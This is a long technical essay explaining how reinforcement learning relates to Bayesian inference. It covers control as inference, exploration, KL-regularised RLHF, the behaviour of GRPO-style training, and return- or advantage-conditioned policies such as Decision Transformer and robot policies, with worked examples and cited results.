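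Tolpin's posterior over whole policies also omits the optimality variable, which he counts among "fictitious observations", but it gives a different answer. Suppose catching the train is worth 5 and missing it 0, with the diary's success rates of 0.9 for cycling and 0.3 for the bus. With an optimality variable, the probability of cycling is 0.75, nearly the same as conditioning on catching the train. Tolpin's method gives 0.95. The methods differ because Tolpin's averages the value over possible outcomes before taking the exponential, while the optimality variable requires taking the exponential of each outcome's value before averaging.

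Tolpin still judges each policy by its expected return. He gives up the simple backward pass from the last step to the first, and needs a sampling method to approximate the posterior. I think this tradeoff is reasonable when the environment is random, but the benefit is much smaller in a deterministic environment with no repeated states.

### When the environment is unknown

So far the commuter has known how long each route takes, or at least how often it succeeds. A reinforcement learning agent usually has to learn such things by trial and error. In *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020) argue that control as inference handles this learning badly because its "posterior" ignores the agent's uncertainty about the environment.

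Their example has N actions. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives either 2 every time or −2 every time, and the agent considers these equally likely. All the other actions give slightly less than 1 (0.999 in their experiment). An agent with many turns ahead should try action 2 once, then repeat it if the reward was 2 and otherwise switch to action 1 for good. The average loss compared with always taking the best action, called *regret*, is then 1.5, because half the time the agent loses 3 by getting −2 on the first turn when it could have had 1.

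Soft Q-learning, the algorithm based on control as inference, gives action 2 a weight of exp(0) = 1, because its expected reward is 0, and gives every other action a weight of about 2.7. With 100 actions, the agent tries action 2 about once in 270 turns. It spends nearly 99% of its turns on the 98 actions that give a reward of 0.999, although its information already rules them out as the best action. Multiplying the rewards by 5 reduces the probability of trying action 2 to less than one in ten thousand.

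The true probability that action 2 is best is 0.5. The core of the objection is that what control as inference calls a posterior probability of optimality is generally not closely related to the probability, given what the agent knows, that an action is optimal.

O'Donoghue and colleagues compared the regret of several methods on this problem. *Thompson sampling*, which picks each policy with the probability that it is the best given the data so far, had an average regret of 2. The regret of soft Q-learning grew in proportion to the number of actions at the best temperature, and would typically grow exponentially at other temperatures.

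They also tested a modified version of control as inference called K-learning, whose regret was at most 2.2. K-learning takes the exponential of an action's unknown true value and then averages over the agent's uncertainty about it. Because exponentials exaggerate high values, an action that might be very good gets a large weight. With 100 actions and the rewards multiplied by 5, this weighting gives action 2 a probability of 0.43.

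The same pattern appeared in DeepSea, a grid in which the agent finds the reward only by moving right at every step, and each move right carries a small penalty. Thompson sampling and K-learning worked on large grids, whether they used tables of values or small neural networks, while soft Q-learning did not.

The objection doesn't apply to planning in a known environment, and O'Donoghue and colleagues grant that algorithms from control as inference can perform extremely well where exploration is not the bottleneck. But the objection does count against Levine's claim that the framework supplies a natural exploration strategy, because acting more randomly makes an agent explore without directing it toward what it doesn't yet know.

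*Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue, 2023) repairs the framework by making optimality a genuine event. It defines a state and action as optimal at a given step if an agent following the best policy would reach that state and take that action at that step. Whether they are optimal depends on the environment, so an agent can be uncertain about it and learn more.

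Their example is a chain of L states. Moving right gives a tiny negative reward, leaving the chain gives zero, and the last state gives either +1 or −1 with equal probability. Soft Q-learning moves right with a probability of about 0.5 at each state, so the number of episodes it needs to reach the end grows at least as fast as 2^L, which is on the order of a million for a chain of 20 states. An agent that draws its actions from the true posterior needs two episodes on average. It moves right from the first state with probability 0.5 and then always continues, because being further along the chain is consistent with optimal behaviour only if the last state gives +1.

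The true posterior is usually too hard to compute, so Tarbouriech and colleagues approximate it with a variational method called VAPOR. They prove that, under standard assumptions about the agent's prior beliefs, its average regret per step shrinks towards zero as it gains experience. In DeepSea, VAPOR learned faster than Thompson sampling and K-learning as the grid grew. On 57 Atari games, a simplified version reached a standard agent's peak score with about half as much play. It needed about a third less play than the same agent with a fixed entropy bonus.

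In this version, the agent uses the rewards and transitions it observes to work out how probable it is that an action belongs to the best policy, and nobody sets the optimality variable to 1. All of the evidence comes from the environment. The goal of earning reward enters through the definition of "best", which determines what the agent is trying to find out.

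## In what sense is reward training of a language model a Bayesian update?

Unlike most of the agents discussed so far, a language model starts with useful habits, learned from a huge amount of text, and its developers want to keep most of them. The model assigns a probability to every possible text and writes by choosing one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time.

Developers then train the model to give answers that people like. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of texts, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which text they prefer. Further training adjusts the language model to earn high scores from the reward model, with a penalty for KL divergence from the original model. This is KL-regularised reinforcement learning, with the original model as the prior policy. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties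 is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that this procedure is a Bayesian update in which the reward supplies the evidence. That is exactly true of the distribution that training aims at, but only loosely true of the networks it produces. Some recent methods no longer aim at that distribution.

### The best policy is a reweighted original

Write π₀(x) for the probability that the original model gives to a text x, r(x) for the reward and β for the strength of the penalty. Training tries to find the distribution π that maximises

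J(π) = E_π[r(x)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

The solution is the original distribution multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled:

π\*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β)

To prove this, take the logarithm of the formula for π\* and solve for the reward:

r(x) = β log(π\*(x) / π₀(x)) + β log Z

Now put this into J and write out the KL divergence. The terms in π₀ cancel, which leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*)

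The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence in the second term is zero when π equals π\* and positive otherwise, so only π\* maximizes the objective.

Suppose the original model can write just three sentences, with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the rewards are 0, 1 and 2.

| Target | First sentence | Second sentence | Third sentence | Expected reward | KL divergence from the original |
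|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0 |
| β = 5 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| β = 1 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.34 |
| β = 0.2 | 0.0003 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.99 | 2.22 |
| No penalty | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2.30 |

The third sentence starts out one-seventh as likely as the first. At β = 1, the reward multiplies those odds by e², about 7.4, so the third sentence ends up slightly more likely than the first. Always writing the third sentence would earn the full reward of 2 but incur a penalty of 2.30, which is worse than leaving the model unchanged.

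This is the same posterior that control as inference gives for a deterministic environment, except that the prior is a trained model instead of a uniform distribution. The environment is deterministic here because adding a given token to a given text always produces the same longer text.

### Training as variational inference

A real network can't represent every distribution over texts, and π\* usually lies outside its range. But J differs from −β KL(π ‖ π\*) only by a constant, so any change to the network that raises J also brings it closer to π\*. Training is therefore variational inference restricted to the family of distributions that the network can represent.

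Korbak and colleagues derive the same result from an optimality variable, assuming that rewards are zero or less and β = 1. Subtracting 2 from every reward in the example makes them all zero or less. The original model then produces an "optimal" sentence with probability 0.27, whose logarithm is −1.32. The training objective can never exceed −1.32, and it equals −1.32 only when the trained model matches the posterior. Statisticians call this an evidence lower bound.

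How literally we can treat the reward as evidence depends on which reward we use. Korbak and colleagues consider a reward equal to the log-probability that a text is inoffensive. With β = 1, the posterior is then the original model conditioned on an ordinary event, writing something inoffensive. With β = 0.2, the formula counts that event five times, as multiplying the commuter's rewards by 5 did. Scores from a reward model usually aren't the log-probability of any event, so with them the likelihood is again a stipulation.

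### The case against calling it reinforcement learning

Korbak and colleagues begin with the case of no penalty, where the best policy puts all its probability on the text with the highest reward, or shares it among the texts that tie. They call this *distribution collapse*. It happens even when exploration is good and the reward is well chosen. If a reward model ranked all poems perfectly, the best policy would still write only the top-ranked ones, and users would not want the same poem every time. Korbak and colleagues cite studies of translation, summarisation, story generation and other tasks in which training on reward alone made a model's output less fluent and more repetitive.

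They concede that a translator might need only the single best output. But they point out that a full distribution also shows how uncertain the model is, and that the most probable output is often poor.

The paper's second argument is that the Bayesian view separates *modelling*, which is choosing the target distribution, from *inference*, which is producing texts that follow it. A trained model can fall short because someone chose the wrong target or because training didn't get close to the right one, and these problems need different fixes. A target also need not come from a numerical reward. To stop a model from cursing, one can multiply π₀(x) by a filter b(x) that is 1 for clean texts and 0 for texts with a curse, then rescale. (The paper's printed definition reverses these two values, but its explanation makes the intention clear.) This is the same operation as tearing pages out of the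 commuter's diary. If the first of the three sentences contains a curse, the probabilities of the other two rise from 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.67 and 0.33.

Their last argument is a "double dissociation". Reinforcement learning without KL minimisation makes the model degenerate. They report that KL minimisation works well even without reinforcement learning in Generative Distributional Control, which minimises the divergence in the opposite direction, from the target to the model. They infer that KL minimisation, rather than reward maximisation, explains the success of RLHF. One can still describe RLHF as reinforcement learning by folding the KL penalty into the reward, but they consider this only a redescription.

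The second half of this argument shows less than it seems to. Generative Distributional Control doesn't maximise reward, but it still needs the task's preferences to define its target. Without them the target would be π₀, and the model would learn nothing. The proof above also lets us redescribe inference as reward maximisation, as well as the reverse. Korbak and colleagues reply that the folded reward contains the model's own probabilities, so it changes as the model learns, and that the Bayesian view explains why anybody would choose such a reward, while reinforcement learning doesn't. That is a good reason to prefer their description, but it doesn't show that the reward is unnecessary. The first half of the argument is an empirical claim, and training runs from 2025 and 2026 bear on it.

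### Reaching the target without training

Training is only one way to get the posterior. The simplest alternative is to draw a sentence from the original model, keep it with probability exp((r − 2)/β), and otherwise draw again. The kept sentences follow the posterior exactly. At β = 1, this method keeps the three sentences with probabilities 0.14, 0.37 and 1, and accepts about a quarter of all draws. At β = 0.2, it accepts only one draw in ten. For long texts, it can need impractically many draws to accept one.

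*Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) uses a more efficient sampler for language models that carry out tasks in many steps. Developers can often use such a model only through a company's interface, so they can't change its parameters. The method collects the model's attempts at some training tasks and trains a smaller network to predict, from an unfinished attempt, how much reward is still to come. On a new task it runs 15 attempts in parallel and, at chosen steps, resamples them, favouring those with higher predicted reward, much as Piche and colleagues' planner did with simulated futures. If the network exactly predicted a soft value like the one in control as inference, the sample would converge on the posterior as the number of attempts grew. In practice the network learns ordinary expected reward, which is easier to estimate.

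They tested it on online shopping (WebShop), simulated science experiments (SciWorld) and crafting items in a text game (TextCraft). The relevant comparison is with the best of 15 separate attempts, which uses the same number of tries.

| Model and task | One attempt | Best of 15 | Agentic Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, WebShop | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, SciWorld | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
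| GPT-4.1-mini, TextCraft | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5.1, WebShop | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.1, SciWorld | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.1, TextCraft | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.79 |

Most of the improvement over one attempt comes from trying 15 times. The method adds to that improvement in five of the six cases and reduces it in the other, GPT-5.1 on TextCraft. Hwang and colleagues suspect that GPT-5.1's attempts there were already so good and so alike that the small network couldn't tell them apart and discarded some that would have succeeded. The scores in the last two columns are for the best of 15 attempts, so they measure how useful the method is, not how closely its sample matches the posterior.

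On SciWorld, a small Qwen model using this method with 25 attempts scored higher than the same model after reinforcement learning, according to scores from another paper.

GPT-5.1 stays the same throughout. The preference for high reward is in the small network and the rule for redrawing attempts, whereas reinforcement learning builds it into the language model's own parameters. In principle, both systems could produce the same distribution of behaviour, so we can't use that distribution to determine which part of a system has the goal, if any part does.

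### What training optimises in practice

The proof assumes that training maximises J, but many training programs maximise something else. The exact KL divergence is a sum over too many texts to compute, so programs estimate it from samples. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, studied two common estimators, −log ρ and ρ − 1 − log ρ, where ρ is a sampled token's probability under the original model divided by its probability under the model in training. Both give the right divergence on average, but training also needs the right *gradient*, the direction in which to adjust the parameters. The gradient depends on whether the program subtracts the estimate from the reward or adds it to the loss, the quantity it minimises directly.

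Only one of the four combinations, −log ρ in the reward, gives the right gradient on average. The same estimator in the loss has an average gradient of zero, so it applies no penalty on average, and it made some training runs unstable. The other estimator led to collapse when placed in the reward, but gave stable training with a biased gradient when placed in the loss. *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), a popular algorithm that generates several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average, uses this last combination. A developer who runs GRPO with its usual penalty therefore isn't optimising J. In Shah and colleagues' tests on two models with seven and eight billion parameters, the unbiased version performed better, both on the mathematics it was trained for and on other subjects.

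Korbak and colleagues also had no explanation for why, in earlier RLHF experiments, the expected reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. Their formula partly explains this. When β is large, the gain in reward is about V/β and the KL divergence is about V/(2β²), where V is the variance of the reward under the original model, so the gain is proportional to the square root of the divergence. But this relation compares the optima for different values of β, while the experiments followed models through training, and the theorem doesn't show that a model passes through those optima during training.

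### Training without a penalty

Much recent training aims to improve reasoning by rewarding answers that a program checks and finds correct. For a reward of 1 or 0, *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the penalised optimum, which adds 1/β to the original model's log-odds of a correct answer. The relative probabilities of the correct answers stay the same, as do those of the incorrect answers. If the original model is right 20% of the time, the optimum is right 40% of the time at β = 1 and 97% at β = 0.2, but it still gives some wrong answers at any positive β. The penalty therefore preserves some of the original model's mistakes as well as its strengths. The same paper reports that some developers have removed the penalty to encourage exploration, citing DAPO, a 2025 training recipe, and SimpleTIR, a method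 for models that use tools.

By the first half of the double dissociation, these methods should produce degenerate models. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, compared several of them on AIME, an American mathematics competition. A Qwen model with four billion parameters solved 13.3% of the 2026 problems before training, and 43.3% after training with GRPO without a penalty, with DAPO, or with GRPO and a penalty. So reward maximisation without the penalty more than tripled accuracy, and adding the penalty didn't raise it further. In fairness to Korbak and colleagues, these algorithms also clip each update to stop the model from moving far in one step, so they aren't pure reward maximisation.

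But accuracy fell abruptly when training went on for longer. Huang and colleagues saw this with GRPO, DAPO and a related method called GSPO, even with the KL penalty. In these experiments the penalty neither explains the early success nor prevents the later failure, so it is hard to attribute all of reward training's success to the KL divergence.

Korbak and colleagues' explanation of collapse doesn't quite fit this kind of training. When every correct answer earns 1, a model that keeps all its ways of being right earns the same reward as one that keeps only one. With a very small penalty, the optimum is close to the original model conditioned on being correct, and it approaches that model as β approaches zero, so the variety of correct answers is preserved. With no penalty, the outcome depends on the details of training.

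Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, worked out those details for a simple case. They trained a very small language model to find paths through a network of 100 points, with a reward of 1 for a valid path. Without a penalty, each step of the basic *policy gradient* algorithm is the same as supervised training on the model's own correct paths. The training therefore repeats the conditioning from the commuter example, using sampled paths.

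Exact conditioning would preserve the relative probabilities of valid paths, but training on samples doesn't. Even when every option the model still considers is valid, each update raises the probability of the option it happened to sample. These updates cancel out on average, but in any one run they shift the probabilities at random. The shifts get smaller as one option takes over, so the model tends to get stuck with it. Wang and colleagues prove that expected diversity keeps falling, or at best stays level, even after the model stops making mistakes on its training problems. In their experiment, the model ended up with one path for each pair of points, and its accuracy on new pairs got worse. A penalty preserved diversity but lowered training accuracy somewhat.

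Huang and colleagues offer a similar explanation for large models. They define a "strategy" as a set of solutions that training strengthens or weakens together. Under certain assumptions about step sizes and solution lengths, they prove that training concentrates on one strategy per problem, and they argue that a model with too few strategies can't stay accurate. They also show that a fixed penalty can't prevent concentration when one strategy's reward exceeds the others' by enough relative to β. The three-sentence example shows the same effect, with one sentence getting probability 0.99 at β = 0.2. They note an exception on GPQA, a science test with four choices per question, where concentration need not lower accuracy.

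Their remedy prompts the model with four different methods for each training problem and keeps any one method from growing much faster than the others. This raised the Qwen model's accuracy on the 2026 problems from 43.3% to 56.7%, or about four more of the competition's 30 problems.

### Forgetting, and going beyond the original

The penalty is also supposed to protect what the model already knew. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) studies a model whose behaviour is a mixture of an old skill, with weight w, and a new one. Supervised training on examples of the new skill minimises the KL divergence from those examples to the model. If the skills don't overlap, the old skill's weight adds log(1/(1 − w)) to that divergence. This is 0.69 when w is one half and zero when w is zero, so training pushes w towards zero even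 if the model had the old skill exactly right. KL-regularised reinforcement learning minimises the divergence from the model to the target instead, which keeps the old skill at whatever weight it has in the target. Supervised training can also keep the old skill if the data include examples of it.

The results are less tidy for large networks, which use the same parameters for many skills. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* describes an experiment with Qwen models of three sizes, trained first on mathematics and then on chat. In its mathematics scores, 100 is the level before chat training and 0 is the level after chat training without a penalty. With the usual penalty, the smallest model scored 68, the middle one 26 and the largest −340, which is far worse than with no penalty. A score that low is possible only if the largest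 model forgot rather little without a penalty. With a penalty in the opposite direction, computed on answers sampled from the original model, the scores were 71, 73 and 45. This second penalty may have worked better because it is much like mixing old examples into the training data.

The paper's own method, CoKL, penalises only changes in the proportions among correct answers. It preserved 72, 75 and 46, and had the best combined score for mathematics and chat on all three models. On a single set of questions, its ideal optimum is the original model conditioned on being right, which always answers correctly and keeps the original proportions among correct answers. In this case, the more exact Bayesian update was therefore also the more useful one, though by a small margin.

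If reward training only reweights what the original model would write, it can only preserve or rebalance behaviour that the model already has, a point Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan make about methods that aim at a reweighted copy of a fixed model. This limit is weaker than it sounds, because a language model normally gives every text some probability, however small. With a reward of 1 or 0 and β = 0.05, the target multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 485 million, so an answer that nobody would ever see from the original model could dominate the target. The tighter limit is that training by trial and error has to come across the answer before it can reinforce it.

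Giving a model many attempts can test whether training added new abilities. If training only makes good answers more frequent, the original model should catch up when it gets enough tries. Huang and colleagues cite work by Liang and colleagues in which training raised the success rate on a single attempt but lowered the chance of at least one success in many attempts. This result is consistent with training that narrowed the range of answers the model gives without adding new ones.

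The small path-finding model gives some evidence on the other side. Further supervised training made it steadily worse on new pairs of points, while reinforcement learning made it better, because the model came across correct paths that weren't in its original data. But it had to generate each path before training could reinforce it, so the original model might have written the same paths with enough attempts. Huang and colleagues' remedy also did much better than the other training methods when the Qwen model had 128 attempts at each problem, with a lead of 33 percentage points on the 2026 competition. A larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, had written the prompts that named the four methods, so some of the variety may have come from outside the Qwen model. But the prompts alone brought little or no improvement, and helped only when training also kept the methods in balance.

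## How do models conditioned on a high return choose actions, and how well?

Reward training changes a language model until it normally writes high-scoring text. Developers instead train a *return-conditioned model* only to predict recorded actions, and each record includes the return that followed. To make the model act, somebody requests a high return, and the model predicts what an agent that earned this return would have done. The best-known example is *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021), which uses a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models.

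### Observed in training, requested in use

Chen and colleagues start with recordings of agents, skilled or clumsy. They label every step with its *return-to-go*, the return from that step to the end of the recording. Each recording becomes a repeating sequence of return-to-go, state and action. The transformer reads the sequence up to some state and predicts the next action. The only training objective is to reduce the error in this prediction.

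To use the model, a person supplies the first return-to-go, and the model predicts an action. A program carries out the action, subtracts the reward from the return-to-go, and gives the model the result along with the new state. Suppose the commuter requests a return of 40 under her original rewards, −1 per minute and 60 for boarding the train. The model predicts what she did on mornings with that return, such as cycling for twenty minutes. After five minutes she has received −5, so the return-to-go rises to 45, which equals the 60 for boarding the train minus 15 for the remaining minutes.

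The return-to-go is therefore an observation in training, where it comes from a finished recording, but in use the user chooses it before the episode starts. The network receives both through the same input, with nothing to distinguish them. Unlike the optimality variable, the label is based on measured returns, but the user is still only assuming that the new episode will have a high one.

The request specifies an exact return, so if the commuter asked for −30, a well-trained model would reproduce a morning when she travelled for half an hour and missed her train.

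The model also takes recent steps as input, usually the last 30 in the Atari games that Chen and colleagues used. When they cut this to a single step, the score on Pong fell from 106 to 2.5, on a scale where 100 is a professional player's score. They suggest the earlier steps help the model identify which of the recorded players it is predicting.

### Learning from whatever happened

The idea is slightly older than the decision transformer. In 2019 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed "upside-down" reinforcement learning, which takes the desired reward as an input and learns which actions go with it. The same year, Aviral Kumar, Xue Bin Peng and Sergey Levine published a similar method, reward-conditioned policies. Chen and colleagues consider that method the closest to their own, except that it does not use a history of earlier steps.

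A related technique, *hindsight relabelling*, replaces the return with a goal. Suppose the commuter sets off for the station, takes a wrong turn and ends up at the library. The recording of her trip still shows how to get to the library. Hindsight relabelling treats the place she reached as her goal, so every recording becomes an example of reaching a goal.

One can train a policy on such examples by plain imitation. Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, describe the standard recipe. It takes a recorded state and action, picks a state that the agent reached a random number of steps later, and trains the network to predict the action from the first state and the later one. If g is the later state and π̂ is the policy that made the recordings, the ideal result is

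π(a | s, g) ∝ π̂(a | s) × p(g | s, a)

This is Bayes' rule with "the agent later reaches g" as the evidence. As in the commuter's diary, habit still counts.

### The original scores

Chen and colleagues tested their model on *offline* reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't try actions for itself. They mainly compared it with conservative Q-learning (CQL), which learns values through the Bellman equation and keeps its estimates low for unfamiliar actions. They also tested imitation of all the recordings and of only the best ones.

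| Test | Decision transformer | CQL | Imitation of all | Imitation of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated walking robots, mean of nine datasets | 74.7 | 63.9 | 46.4 | – |
| Breakout | 267.5 | 211.1 | 138.9 | 28.5 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 104.2 | 17.3 | 6.6 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 111.9 | 85.2 | 2.5 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Key-to-Door, success rate | 94.6% | 13.3% | 1.6% | 95.1% |

In the robot tasks, a score of 100 matches an expert policy. In Key-to-Door, the agent has to pick up a key in one room, pass through an empty room, and use the key in a third. The Key-to-Door recordings came from agents that moved at random. "The best" means the top 10% of recordings for Atari and only the successful ones for Key-to-Door.

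The decision transformer led CQL on the walking robots in Chen and colleagues' comparison, which copied CQL's scores from its original paper. *ACT* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2023) used more recent figures for the same nine combinations of robot and dataset, in which CQL averages 73.8 and the decision transformer 72.2.

The decision transformer has a clearer advantage when the reward comes late. In one test, Chen and colleagues held back all of a hopping robot's reward until the end of the episode. CQL's score on the best dataset fell from 111 to 9, while the decision transformer's stayed at 107. CQL has to pass information about the reward back one step at a time, whereas return-to-go labels include it at every step.

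A simpler method is to imitate only the best recordings and discard the rest. On eight robot datasets without expert recordings, imitating the best 10% gave an average score of 56.7, and the decision transformer averaged 56.1. So with plenty of data, the simpler method works just as well. But the Atari agents learned from only 1% of the available recordings, and discarding most of those left too little to learn from. The decision transformer could also learn from the poor games, since they show how the game responds to a player's moves.

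### Asking for more than the recordings contain

In every task Chen and colleagues tested, the model achieved higher returns when they requested higher ones. They report that achieved returns matched requested returns almost perfectly on Pong and on two of the walking robots. On Seaquest, when they requested a return higher than any in the data, the model achieved one.

Asking for a return of 55 isn't strictly conditioning if no morning in the diary has that return, because no entries show what she did on such mornings. The network will still produce an answer, which depends on how it extends the pattern from lower returns. If shorter journeys always went with faster cycling, the extension may be sensible, but training doesn't guarantee this.

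The Atari results are weaker evidence for such extrapolation than they appear. On Qbert and Seaquest, Chen and colleagues requested 2,500 and 1,450 points, which they describe as about five times the highest returns in the data. The model averaged 2,216 and 1,129. Plain imitation, which has no requested return, averaged 2,464 and 969 on the same recordings, so most of the points could be earned without a request. Imitation is also unlikely to average several times the best return in its data, so the returns in the data and the final scores are probably on different scales.

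Requesting a high return can also hurt performance. Chen and colleagues requested roughly an expert's return for most of the walking robots, but for HalfCheetah, whose recordings had lower returns, they got better results by requesting half that.

One of their examples avoids the problem by using the model's own predictions to choose which return to request. They recorded 1,000 random walks on a network of 20 points and trained a transformer to predict returns as well as actions. They then multiplied the predicted probability of each return by the tenth power of a weight that favoured short paths. A two-step path has 1.5 times the weight of a five-step path, and the tenth power increases this ratio to 58. The procedure has the same form as the reweighted language model. The model found paths close to the shortest possible, although it had been trained only on random walks.

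### Joining good parts of different recordings

The recordings did not contain 15.8% of those short paths. The model had combined pieces of different walks, which researchers call *stitching*. An agent that learns from mediocre recordings needs this ability, because the best course of action may be spread over several of them.

Suppose the commuter has recorded two journeys to her office, with a reward of −1 per minute.

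| Day | To the station | Station to office | Return from home | Return from station |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Bicycle, 10 minutes | Slow train, 40 minutes | −50 | −40 |
| Tuesday | On foot, 30 minutes | Express, 15 minutes | −45 | −15 |

The best plan is to cycle and then take the express, for a return of −25. Value learning finds this plan by working backwards. The station is worth −15 because the express is available there, so cycling is worth −10 − 15 = −25 and walking is worth −45.

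A return-conditioned model compares whole journeys instead. The higher return from home went with walking, so the model responds to a request for −45 by choosing to walk. A request for −25 matches neither day but is closer to Tuesday, when she walked. The bicycle has a bad label only because she happened to take a slow train afterwards. If she started by cycling, the remaining request would be −15 and the model would correctly choose the express. Return conditioning can therefore stitch when the labels at each step happen to favour the right action, but it has no general way to use a better option found at the station to revise the choice made at home.

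Gao and colleagues describe three attempts to fix this. One, the Q-learning decision transformer (QDT), first learns values with CQL and uses them to raise labels that are too low. Monday's bicycle ride would then be labelled −25, the return for cycling ten minutes and then taking the express. Another, the elastic decision transformer (EDT), keeps the labels unchanged and varies how much history the model uses, so that it can ignore a bad start.

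Their own method, ACT, replaces the return with the *advantage*, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average in the same state:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

If the commuter takes each train half the time, the station is worth −27.5 on average. Cycling is worth −37.5, walking −57.5 and being at home −47.5. Cycling therefore has an advantage of 10 and walking has an advantage of −10. At the station, the express has an advantage of 12.5 and the slow train −12.5. If she requests a positive advantage at each step, she cycles and takes the express.

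These are the average scores on the walking robots, computed from the results Gao and colleagues list. They took the QDT and EDT figures from those methods' own papers, which don't cover the three datasets that include expert recordings.

| Method | Six datasets without expert recordings | All nine datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Decision transformer | 58.6 | 72.2 |
| QDT | 44.7 | – |
| EDT | 63.4 | – |
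| ACT | 65.9 | 79.6 |
| CQL | 59.8 | 73.8 |
| Implicit Q-learning (IQL), a later value-based method | 67.4 | 76.9 |

QDT did worse than the decision transformer, the method it was meant to improve, while ACT roughly matched the best value-based method. These tasks measure more than stitching, so the scores are only indirect evidence of how well each method stitches. When the reward was withheld until the end of each episode, the ordinary decision transformer did best, averaging 88.0 on four datasets, compared with 81.7 for ACT and 62.7 for IQL. Learned values help with stitching but bring back some of the difficulty with late rewards.

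Advantages also don't require the whole rest of the recording. Returns-to-go do, and the decision transformer, which uses them, did much worse when Gao and colleagues cut the recordings into chunks. An advantage also averages over what might happen next, so a lucky outcome has less influence on the label. ACT still needs a target advantage, and it trains another network to estimate the highest one available in each state.

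### Good and bad as labels

The label can be as simple as "good" or "bad". In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Tomasz Korbak and colleagues automatically scored passages of training text for faults such as offensive language or leaked personal details, and marked each passage as good or bad. The language model learned to predict text after either mark, and users then prompted it with the good mark. This reduced the rate of undesirable text by up to a factor of ten while the model kept its general abilities. The model still learned about language from bad passages, which filtering would have removed.

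In robotics, developers have combined such labels with *diffusion models*, which start from random noise and remove it in small steps to produce an output. Decision Diffuser, which Anurag Ajay and colleagues published in 2023, generates a stretch of the future, given a requested return. Frans and colleagues generate only the next action, with a much smaller network, and label it 1 if its estimated advantage is zero or more and 0 otherwise. They hide the label in a tenth of the training examples, so the same network also learns what the agent usually does.

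When the network generates an action, it makes two predictions at each step, one with the good label and one with no label. A technique called *classifier-free guidance* combines them:

(1 − w) × prediction without the label + w × prediction with the label

With w = 0 the agent follows its habits, and with w = 1 it conditions on the label. A larger w exaggerates the difference between the two. Under ideal assumptions, the resulting policy is

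π_w(a | s) ∝ π̂(a | s) × p(good | s, a)^w

If "good" means catching the train, setting w to 2 or 3 gives the commuter the same policy as conditioning on success two or three times in a row. The user can change w without retraining the network.

Frans and colleagues prove that reweighting the recorded policy's actions gives a policy at least as good, provided the weights are never negative and never fall as the advantage rises. The exponential weights of KL-regularised reinforcement learning are a special case. The proof doesn't explain all of their results, however. With labels of 0 and 1, changing the exponent w leaves the weights the same, so in theory it should make no difference, but in their experiments a larger w often helped.

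In its developers' tests, CFGRL scored highest or tied for highest on 13 of 17 simulated tasks against other ways of getting a policy from the same learned values. However, each task had only four training runs, and scores sometimes differed greatly between runs.

The same method also improved goal-conditioned imitation without a value function. With w fixed at 3, the success rate was higher than with ordinary conditioning on 17 of 24 tasks, lower on three and the same on four. Success rose from 4% to 30% in the largest simple maze and from 13% to 37% in a task with one cube and camera images, but stayed at zero on the hardest puzzles.

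### Robots told that the action is good

CFGRL had worked only in simulation. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how the robotics company Physical Intelligence applied a closely related method to real robots. The policy receives camera images, a command such as "make me an espresso", and one of two short texts, "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative". It then produces movements for two robot arms.

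The labels come from a separate network that estimates, for each moment in a recording, how many steps remain until the task succeeds, and gives a very low value if it predicts failure. An action gets the positive label if it improves this estimate by more than a threshold. Corrections from a human operator always get the positive label, on the assumption that operators correct well. The company trains both networks on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, lets the robots attempt a task, labels the attempts, and trains again. When the robot is in use, it always receives the positive label as text input.

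Amin and colleagues usually keep w at 1 because large values can push the movements to extremes. Instead, they make the label more demanding by adjusting its threshold for each task.

Practice on the robots more than doubled successes per hour at making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failures. Success rates exceeded 90% on all the main tasks except varied laundry. In another test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with its collar facing up, from a starting position where the earlier policy often failed. After two rounds of practice without human corrections, it succeeded 97% of the time.

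Most of these comparisons are between a policy before and after practice, so they don't show how much the labels contributed. Amin and colleagues tested this more directly on T-shirts and shorts by using the same recordings to train policies with two established methods, one that weights good actions more heavily in imitation and one that follows a policy gradient. Both policies completed far fewer items per hour than the label-conditioned policy. This is good evidence that the labels help, although it comes from a single task and from the company that developed the method.

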